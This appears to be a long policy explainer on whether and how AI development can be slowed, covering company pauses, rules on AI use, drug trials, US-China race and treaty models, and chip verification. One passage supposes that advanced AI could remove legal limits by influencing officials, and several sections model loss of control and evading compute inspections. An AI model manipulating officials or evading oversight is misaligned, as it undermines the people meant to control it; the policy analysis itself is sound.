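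OpenAI's new monitoring could delay the company more than either pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. If it covered all of OpenAI's work, the effect would be like losing a sixth of the company's chips, which a company whose compute triples every year would make up in two months. The actual delay is smaller because monitoring covers only part of the company's work, but it continues after the pauses have ended.

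OpenAI's rival Anthropic also paused some training in the summer, and some people in the industry credited the employees' letter on pacing for both companies' pauses, according to Fortune (2026). By late October Anthropic had also postponed a pretraining run. But it released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI said in November that this pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it had made such decisions without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards.

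OpenAI's pauses could have changed when any company first reached a given capability only if OpenAI was ahead of everyone else, and then probably by a few weeks at most. If Anthropic was level or ahead, the pauses mainly changed which company would get there first. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies agree on shared standards. Only six months before OpenAI's first pause, however, Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause training of models it could not control, so the recent record is mixed.

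### Which dates moved

| Restriction | Delay for those it covered | Effect on the world's capability date |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | An unknown part of China's lag of about seven months | None visible |
| Opposition to data centres | Individual projects cancelled or delayed | None visible so far |
| EU AI Act | No release clearly delayed by the Act | None visible |
| Mythos hold | Four months for Anthropic's customers, at most three for the public | None visible |
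| OpenAI's pauses | Two weeks and 11 days of some training, plus the cost of monitoring | A few weeks at most |

The Mythos hold is the only one of these restrictions that probably caused a worldwide delay, which was to public access to a certain level of hacking ability. The chip controls are the most likely to have delayed a single country, and they are the only restriction here that has lasted long enough and covered enough compute to change a country's rate of progress. The steady lag suggests that any change has been small.

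Small effects would be very hard to detect at the frontier. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic came while all these restrictions were in force or about to begin. Progress might have been even faster without them, but METR's measurements are too uncertain to show a delay of a few weeks.

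## Can rules on use slow the transformation once capable AI exists?

The restrictions on AI developers have so far had little visible effect on what AI can do. Rules on use affect when AI transforms the economy, because they can keep it out of hospitals, courts and government offices even as the models improve. Most of these rules are much older than AI.

### Rules that keep a person in the process

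Licensing laws reserve certain work for qualified people. In the United States, only lawyers may give legal advice. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have a chatbot coach a defendant in traffic court after its chief executive said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. Illinois added a similar rule in 2025, when it banned AI from providing psychotherapy.

Liability law slows the use of AI less directly. Patients can sue a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI model, so a careful doctor checks the advice, which takes time. Many medical devices need a regulator's approval, and new drugs need clinical trials. Procurement rules slow governments' own use of new technology. A cloud service usually has to pass a federal security review before an American agency can store data on it, and the review has often taken a year or more.

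Most of these rules require a person to do, check or sign something, and few forbid AI outright. Where a person is required, the hours that person can work limit how much AI adds.

### "Normal technology"

The best-known case that AI will be adopted slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to arrive. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slower process of organisations changing how they work, and argue that a sudden advance in methods does not speed up the later stages.

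"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety limits how fast AI is adopted in high-stakes work, and that regulators often enforce this limit. Earlier work it cites examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex tools can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Software from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. Safety also slows learning from real use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not put unsafe cars on the road just to collect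 data faster.

The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users set the pace, and that hospitals and courts are the most cautious. It cited a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and noted that most of this use had bypassed their institutions. It also saw no reason why AI must always need so much data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

Its main point was that these speed limits do not apply inside AI companies, which can use their newest models in their own research without anyone's permission. If AI there builds much more capable AI, the new AI could help remove the other limits, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

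In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that doctors mostly use AI for mundane work such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage riskier uses. The two surveys' results differ too much for both to describe the profession well. Even if the higher figure is right, a doctor who consults ChatGPT still has to see each patient, so the hospital treats about as many people as before.

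The argument about AI companies is about when capable AI will exist, and the argument about hospitals is about when it will transform the economy, so both could be right for years. The disagreement is over whether more capable AI could then overcome legal and institutional limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could not overcome them by improving its own design, but they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic makes that caveat more important now than when they wrote it.

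In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, and do it faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that things would not be normal if companies developed and deployed such AI within a decade.

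### Adoption in 2026

Adoption has so far been gradual, as both groups expected. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of employees used AI at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Capability has grown much faster, as measured by METR's time horizons.

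Law explains only part of this gap, because most businesses that don't use AI face no rule against it. Habit, unreliable models and a lack of suitable products probably matter more for the average firm, while rules matter more in medicine, law and transport. Slow adoption today is also weak evidence of how quickly AI will spread in later years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI's impacts can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike past technologies.

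### When the law reserves a fifth of the work

Economists call a task a weak link if a shortage of it limits everything else. Suppose a law lets only people do certain tasks, which now account for 20% of spending, and AI makes all other tasks almost free. If the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions, as each operation needs one surgeon, output would grow only if more people did the reserved work.

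Real economies are more flexible, because people can use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for fixed proportions. Let R be the quantity of reserved tasks and F the quantity of free ones, both as multiples of today's. Total output, also as a multiple of today's, is then

Y = (0.2 × R^(−m) + 0.8 × F^(−m))^(−1 ÷ m), where m = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

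If σ is below 1, m is positive, so the second term shrinks towards zero as F grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of R × 0.2^(−1 ÷ m), however much AI produces. If σ is 0.5, m is 1 and the ceiling is 5 times R.

| Elasticity | Ceiling if the same number of people do the reserved tasks | Ceiling if every worker moves into them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No growth | 5 times today's output |
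| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 7.5 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times |

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5, but published estimates range from below one to above one. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. An elasticity of 0.2 gives the same result. American income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870. At that rate, output would reach 1.5 times today's level, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.2, in about 20 years, and 5 times, the ceiling at 0.5, in about 80. The reserved fifth could therefore prevent a transformation or merely limit its size, depending on the elasticity.

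The ceilings in the second column are much higher because five times as many people do the reserved work. A rule that lets anyone do this work therefore limits the transformation far less than one that also restricts entry to the profession, since displaced accountants cannot quickly become surgeons.

The example also assumes that AI never helps with reserved tasks. If the law requires only a doctor's signature, and AI preparation lets each doctor handle ten times as many patients, R and the ceiling both rise tenfold. The example further assumes that nobody evades the rule or buys the service abroad, which may be its least realistic assumption.

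Most weak links in economists' models are technical limits on what machines can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate a future in which the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only once machines can do the last tasks that people still perform. In their model, a law that permanently reserved some of those tasks for people would prevent the explosion. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that these forecasts are far too slow because automation will come earlier. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. That may be right about technical limits, but earlier automation does not change legal limits, such as rules on who may sign a prescription.

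### Would competition wear the rules away?

As other tasks become almost free, nearly all spending goes to those reserved for humans, and the reward for getting around the rule grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the reserved share from 20% to 10% would double the ceiling on output. A country that relaxed its rules first could become much richer than its neighbours, and firms everywhere would lobby for the same exemptions. Some rules are already loosening. In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets an AI system renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor.

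But the same shift in spending makes licence holders richer and gives them more reason to defend their monopoly. Competition within a country also doesn't necessarily weaken a rule that binds every firm equally. Narayanan and Kapoor cite meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its permission to operate in California, and fell behind.

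Foreign competition matters most for work that crosses borders easily. An engineering firm can lose customers to a country where AI does the drafting, but a nursing home cannot lose residents that way. Even costly rules can last, as European limits on genetically modified crops have for decades. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people too quickly dismiss court cases, compliance and political resistance by citing "competitive pressures". The rules will most likely erode unevenly, with local, high-stakes services changing last.

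Rules on use do much less to slow misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A society could therefore face new dangers from AI years before it gets most of the economic benefit.

### New drugs

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory and in animals typically takes three to six years. Clinical trials and regulatory review took another 10.5 years on average, according to the industry group BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates* (2021).

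| Stage | Usual length | What AI can shorten | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory and animal tests | 3–6 years | Most of the search and design | Making the drug and testing its safety |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 2.3 years | Planning and recruitment | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2: first test of benefit | 3.6 years | Choice of dose and patients | Waiting for the disease to respond |
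| Phase 3: large trials | 3.3 years | Recruitment and analysis | Long-term effects and rare harms |
| Approval | 1.3 years | Preparing and reading the application | The regulator's decision |

AI has already shortened the first stage. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target and design a drug for a fatal lung disease, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In 2025 the company published promising results from a trial with 71 patients, but the trial was too small to show that the drug was safe and effective enough to sell.

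If the first stage now takes 4.5 years and AI reduces it to six months, total development time falls from 15 years to 11. AI may also choose drugs that are more likely to work. About 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Doubling that share would produce twice as many medicines from the same number of trials, though each medicine would take as long as before.

COVID vaccines show how fast the stages after design can go. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took almost all of those 11 months, even with great urgency and overlapping trials. COVID was unusually easy to study, because so many people were catching it that a difference between vaccine and placebo appeared within months. A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease may have to treat each patient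 for 18 months.

Amodei argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. He is partly right, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But safety testing has its own minimums, however well the drug works. Researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000. For drugs meant for long-term use, international guidelines also recommend that at least 100 people have taken the drug for a year.

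Approval rules can still cause avoidable delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* blames the American drug regulator for holding back beta blockers, AIDS treatments and COVID tests. But the official review is a small part of the 10.5 years. Abolishing the trials as well would give patients new drugs sooner, but no one would know which ones worked, and about 70% of drugs fail in phase 2.

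If AI designed many excellent drugs in 2028, most would reach patients in the late 2030s at the usual pace, or around 2033 if trials and approval took half as long. A rapid advance in biology could therefore be visible in laboratories for years before it affected life expectancy. Patients are more likely to benefit quickly from drugs that have already been through trials. American doctors are allowed to prescribe an approved drug for a disease other than the one it was approved for, so AI that finds new uses for old drugs could help some patients almost at once.

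### A tax on highly capable models

Most of the rules above slow adoption as a side effect. In June 2026, felipecalerof proposed slowing it deliberately if AI threatened mass unemployment. Governments would tax the use of AI models at a rate that rises with their capability, so that weaker models, which may mostly help workers, stay cheap. On this view, a tax suits a harm that grows smoothly because the most valuable uses can continue while the least valuable become too expensive. The tax would also raise money when revenue from wage taxes might be falling.

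If job losses depended on the total amount of AI use and had little to do with capability, a flat tax rate would be better, and without job losses there would be no tax. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so there is not yet a case for starting the tax. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, but GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Slower adoption would give up part of that gain.

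The proposal describes several of its own weaknesses. Officials would need to measure capability, and the computing power used per query is a poor guide to it. The link between greater capability and job losses is also an assumption, since automation can create new tasks as well as remove old ones.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how high the tax can go. Suppose an employee does a piece of work for $100, the best model does it for $10, and an open-weight model on the firm's own computers does it for $15. The firm would switch to the open-weight model if the tax were more than $5, but the tax would have to be more than $90 to save the employee's job. The tax could work only while open-weight models were too weak to do the work, or if governments could tax their use too.

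A tax on customers' use would reduce AI companies' revenue, which might slow research a little. But the companies could still use their best models to build better ones, so felipecalerof pairs the tax with limits on research compute.

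## Can restraint survive competition between countries?

A limit on research compute slows the country that adopts it and leaves its rivals free to continue. Vinge made this objection in 1993, and American politicians now make it about China. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. How much a country loses by stopping alone depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly its rival would catch up.

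### A short lead and a longer catch-up

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's average of seven months. But the AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave Chinese developers with no newer American work to learn from.

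Others expect a pause to gain less time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The economist Li Gan's model shows how the catch-up time can be twice the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. If a is the follower's own research, G is the gap and δ is the share it closes, then

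monthly progress = a + δ × G

and a follower whose rival has stopped catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. Each month, the follower must then gain about 3.4 units from its own research and close about 13% of the gap through diffusion.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
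|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower would close the gap in six months if it kept up its initial speed. It takes a year because it has less and less left to learn from the leader, and eventually advances only through its own slow research.

In the full version of Gan's model, compute grows, AI speeds up research, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan chose it to match the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, so the model shows how both estimates could be right but is not independent evidence that they are. A follower with half the leader's compute could keep pace without any diffusion, and would then catch up in six months, which matches Scher and colleagues' figure. Chinese companies seem to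 have much less than half, which suggests that they depend heavily on diffusion.

A government that wants more time can try to slow the follower. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds a little over one month. Better security would also help, because American companies cannot yet reliably keep foreign intelligence agencies out. If they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

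### Domestic rules that could raise global risk

Gan also modelled the risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. As in his model of a single company's pause, the dangerous period is the 18 months between automated software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts. He took that length and the 75% risk at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a second country racing six months behind raises the worldwide risk to 80%. The table shows what happens if only the leading country adopts a rule.

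| Leader's rule | Worldwide risk | Part of the risk that comes from the follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points |
| Ceiling on risk in any month | 97% | 47 points |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 36 points |
| 5% of compute for capabilities research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points |

The ceiling and the rule on older models would both make the leader safer if it had no rival. But they cause most of their delay late in the period, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast. A limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project prefers rules that add time at higher levels of capability, but Gan's result suggests that this is sound only if the rival slows down too.

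All of these figures depend on the optimistic assumption that once one country completes the period, the danger from the other ends too. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower also completes the period, the worldwide risk is 99% in a race and 94% with the 12-month pause.

### The price of an agreement

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, so the pause can last longer than the leader's 12 months. In Gan's model, a two-year joint pause with continued safety research lowers the worldwide risk to 7%, but the risk is 79% without the generous assumption.

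Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gave the possible outcomes these values, the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Of that, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money not spent on development. But without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses or advances, so both race.

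Monitoring changes this by giving the honest country a chance to discover the cheating and restart in time. The cheat then gets 1.0, the value of a race. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 on average, which equals the 2.5 from cooperating when p is 32%. Inspectors can therefore discourage violations without being nearly certain to catch them. However, at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a country that could not survive one successful violation would want much stricter monitoring.

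Countries have until a secret programme reaches the leader's frozen level to respond to it. That takes 12 months at first, but the time shrinks because chip makers keep producing chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later has more of them. The overhang therefore builds up even while both countries obey the agreement, and inspectors must work faster, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Months left to respond | Cost of sufficient monitoring to each country | Gain from cooperating |
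|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, the cost exceeds the gain, and neither country would willingly pay it. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, pausing together becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If monitoring costs twice as much, or if the two countries have equal compute, an agreement is not worth signing.

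These dates are illustrations. Gan invented the values and the cost of monitoring. His figures for the lead, the catch-up time and the speed of AI progress come from the AI Futures Project, so the two sources cannot independently confirm each other.

The dates also depend heavily on the assumptions. The values above assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's own simulation gives 80%. At 80%, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes a race more survivable after about six months, so cooperation becomes possible, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, but in his simulation a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, and the leader still finishes first after it restarts.

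The shrinking response time depends less on these choices, because it requires only that compute keeps growing while capability stays the same. Slower chip production would therefore help an agreement last. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

### Two proposed agreements

The most detailed proposal for a deal with China is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, keep developing AI under shared limits, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

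Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a stricter treaty. It would also begin with the United States and China, but they think a deal between those two alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years, so they aim to bring in every other country. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains the other proposal.

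| | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, then a pause | No training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring of runs above 10²² |
| Research | Companies publish it | Governments ban or control work that would advance general AI or make checks harder |
| Checks | Both countries audit the data centres that hold nearly all chips | Groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, must be in monitored sites; inspectors can visit at short notice |
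| Response to cheating | Each country can destroy the other's new computing power | Sanctions, then cyber or military attacks as a last resort |
| Duration | About 11 years | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades; review every three years and 12 months' notice to leave |

The treaty's limit is low enough to make new models on the scale of early 2025 illegal, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Sixteen H100s would need roughly five years to reach the limit, so small groups of chips outside the monitored sites would pose little threat at first.

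Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would any fixed limit on compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 4 × 10²¹ operations, too small to need monitoring, could in five years match what a run at the prohibited limit achieves today. A single discovery can also bring as much improvement as several ordinary months or years of progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The treaty therefore restricts research, though its drafters say they would normally consider such restrictions a bad idea.

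Plan A also aims to slow progress in algorithms, but it relies on openness. A company has less reason to pay for a discovery that it must share with every competitor, and published research is easier for the other country to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worries that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. In a discussion of the plan, one reader said that publication would eventually give everyone an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments had that algorithm, each could run it secretly. Restricting research would therefore do more to stop small groups from building superintelligence than to make the two governments trust each other.

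The proposals also differ on how long an agreement would last. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to build AI that can help make superintelligence safe before the agreement collapses or a hidden project succeeds. Scher and colleagues doubt that such AI would be trustworthy enough for the job. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last much longer in case five years is too short.

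Critics of Plan A have focused on its politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes at length how governments would watch and threaten each other's computing power, but not how they would make decisions together. Under the plan, Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this could cause a crisis instead of preventing one. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive a first strike, so their owner can wait during a false alarm, whereas the owner of a vulnerable data centre might feel it had to act first. He also objects that Canada and Mongolia would have their own views.

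### Checking the chips

Frontier AI should be easier to inspect than the Soviet biological weapons programme would have been, because training it requires thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that owners are using known data centres as declared, and that nobody is hiding others.

For known data centres, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on the network cables that record the traffic between chips. The owner commits to these records before knowing which ones inspectors will examine. Inspectors then choose some at random and rerun the computations in a facility with no outside connection. If the results do not match, the owner's declaration was false. Inspectors need to repeat only a little of the work, because if 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.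 Inspectors can also tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only serving customers, without the owner sending its secrets abroad.

This equipment is not yet ready for use between rival governments. Astral Codex Ten expects that getting it ready will take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concluded that checking data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The cost should be manageable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put it at single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments needed an agreement before the equipment was ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

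Hidden chips are the harder problem. Investigators could trace sales records, look for unexplained electricity use and interview whistleblowers. *Plan A* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

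Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China and more than the roughly 500,000 that Plan A assumes for a secret project. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where Chinese officials could find them, but American inspectors would have to trust that China had declared them all. The smuggled chips will matter less as the total grows, since Plan A assumes the equivalent of about 200 million H100s worldwide by 2029.

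Working inspections would also make Gan's dates too pessimistic. In his model, a cheating country runs its entire normal research programme in secret. If inspectors were watching nearly all the chips, it could secretly use only the hidden ones and would progress far more slowly. But a government could expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres openly. Its rival would know at once and would have little time to respond, as Gan describes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They judged that destroying the existing chips would be too costly and hard to sell politically, although it could give other countries a decade or more of warning.

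### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, called for shared safety standards among democracies and negotiations with countries such as China. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reported that Trump called the danger "a hoax" and wrote of a conspiracy against AI that pleased only China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said companies afraid of their own models didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments also ruled out a halt.

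China's government did not welcome the proposal either. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei had asked the United States to tighten its chip controls and democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to slow it down.

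Gan's model gives this complaint some support. If a race would leave the leader with 60% of the control over advanced AI instead of half, and an agreement preserves that share, the follower gains less by cooperating and has more reason to cheat. Cooperation then ends in month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. Widening the American lead gives the United States more time to pause alone but can make a joint pause harder to negotiate. Plan A tries to avoid this by holding both countries to the same ceiling, which should appeal to the country that is behind.

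China's president, Xi Jinping, was publicly more open to international rules. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, he called for open-source AI and mentioned a proposed global pact on governing AI, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. In Washington later that month, he said AI must always remain under human control. Neither statement committed China to slowing down. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

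Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also began a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump still insisted that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said the country was a year or more ahead and gave this as a reason not to open American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A lead that long would also let the United States pause for longer without falling behind.

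MIRI's suggested path to a treaty includes such a channel early on, along with advance notice of major training runs and some sharing of information about each country's hardware. The September agreement included neither the advance notice nor the information sharing, so it could help the two governments manage an accident but gives them no way to verify a pause.

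## When is delay worth its cost?

Slowing AI postpones its benefits along with its dangers. Amodei began *We Must Pace the Frontier* by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who favours a delay, as he does, has to show that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh the deaths caused by later cures.

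### A break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out, which is 62 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent all these deaths, and a year of delay postpones every cure by a year. The delay then costs 62 million lives. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people. The year of delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

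62 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.75 percentage points

Someone should accept a year's delay if they think the preparation would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if they think it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%.

The assumption that AI would prevent every death is extreme. If it would save 10 million lives a year, the break-even point falls to 0.12 percentage points. It also falls if, because adoption is slow, delaying the capability date by a year delays cures by less than a year.

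A catastrophe is a much greater loss if we count the future generations who would never live. But waiting also puts them at risk, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented could end humanity during the delay. The last column of the table assumes a 0.1% risk per year from such dangers.

| Lives counted | Break-even point, from postponed cures alone | Break-even point, including other dangers |
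|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 10 million saved a year | 0.12 points | 0.22 points |
| People now alive, 62 million saved a year | 0.75 points | 0.85 points |
| The same, and 100 billion future people | 0.06 points | 0.16 points |
| The same, and 10 trillion future people | 0.0006 points | 0.10 points |

If enough people will live in the future, the cures postponed by a delay hardly matter, and the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases other risks. Binder (2021) reached a similar rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

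### Growth, danger and learning

Economists have asked the same question with more realistic assumptions. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, considers how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

How much extinction risk is worth accepting depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. On a well-being scale where zero is no better than being dead, people are now at 6. If every 10% rise in income adds 0.1, another year of AI adds 0.1 to well-being from then on, but carries a 1% chance of losing all of it. The gain and the expected loss are equal when well-being reaches 10. A planner weighing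 the two would therefore run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the gain from a 10% rise instead halves whenever income doubles, the planner would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

Additional years of life lose value more slowly than additional income does. Jones found that a planner should tolerate much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates. The case for haste therefore depends more on AI's medical benefits than on economic growth.

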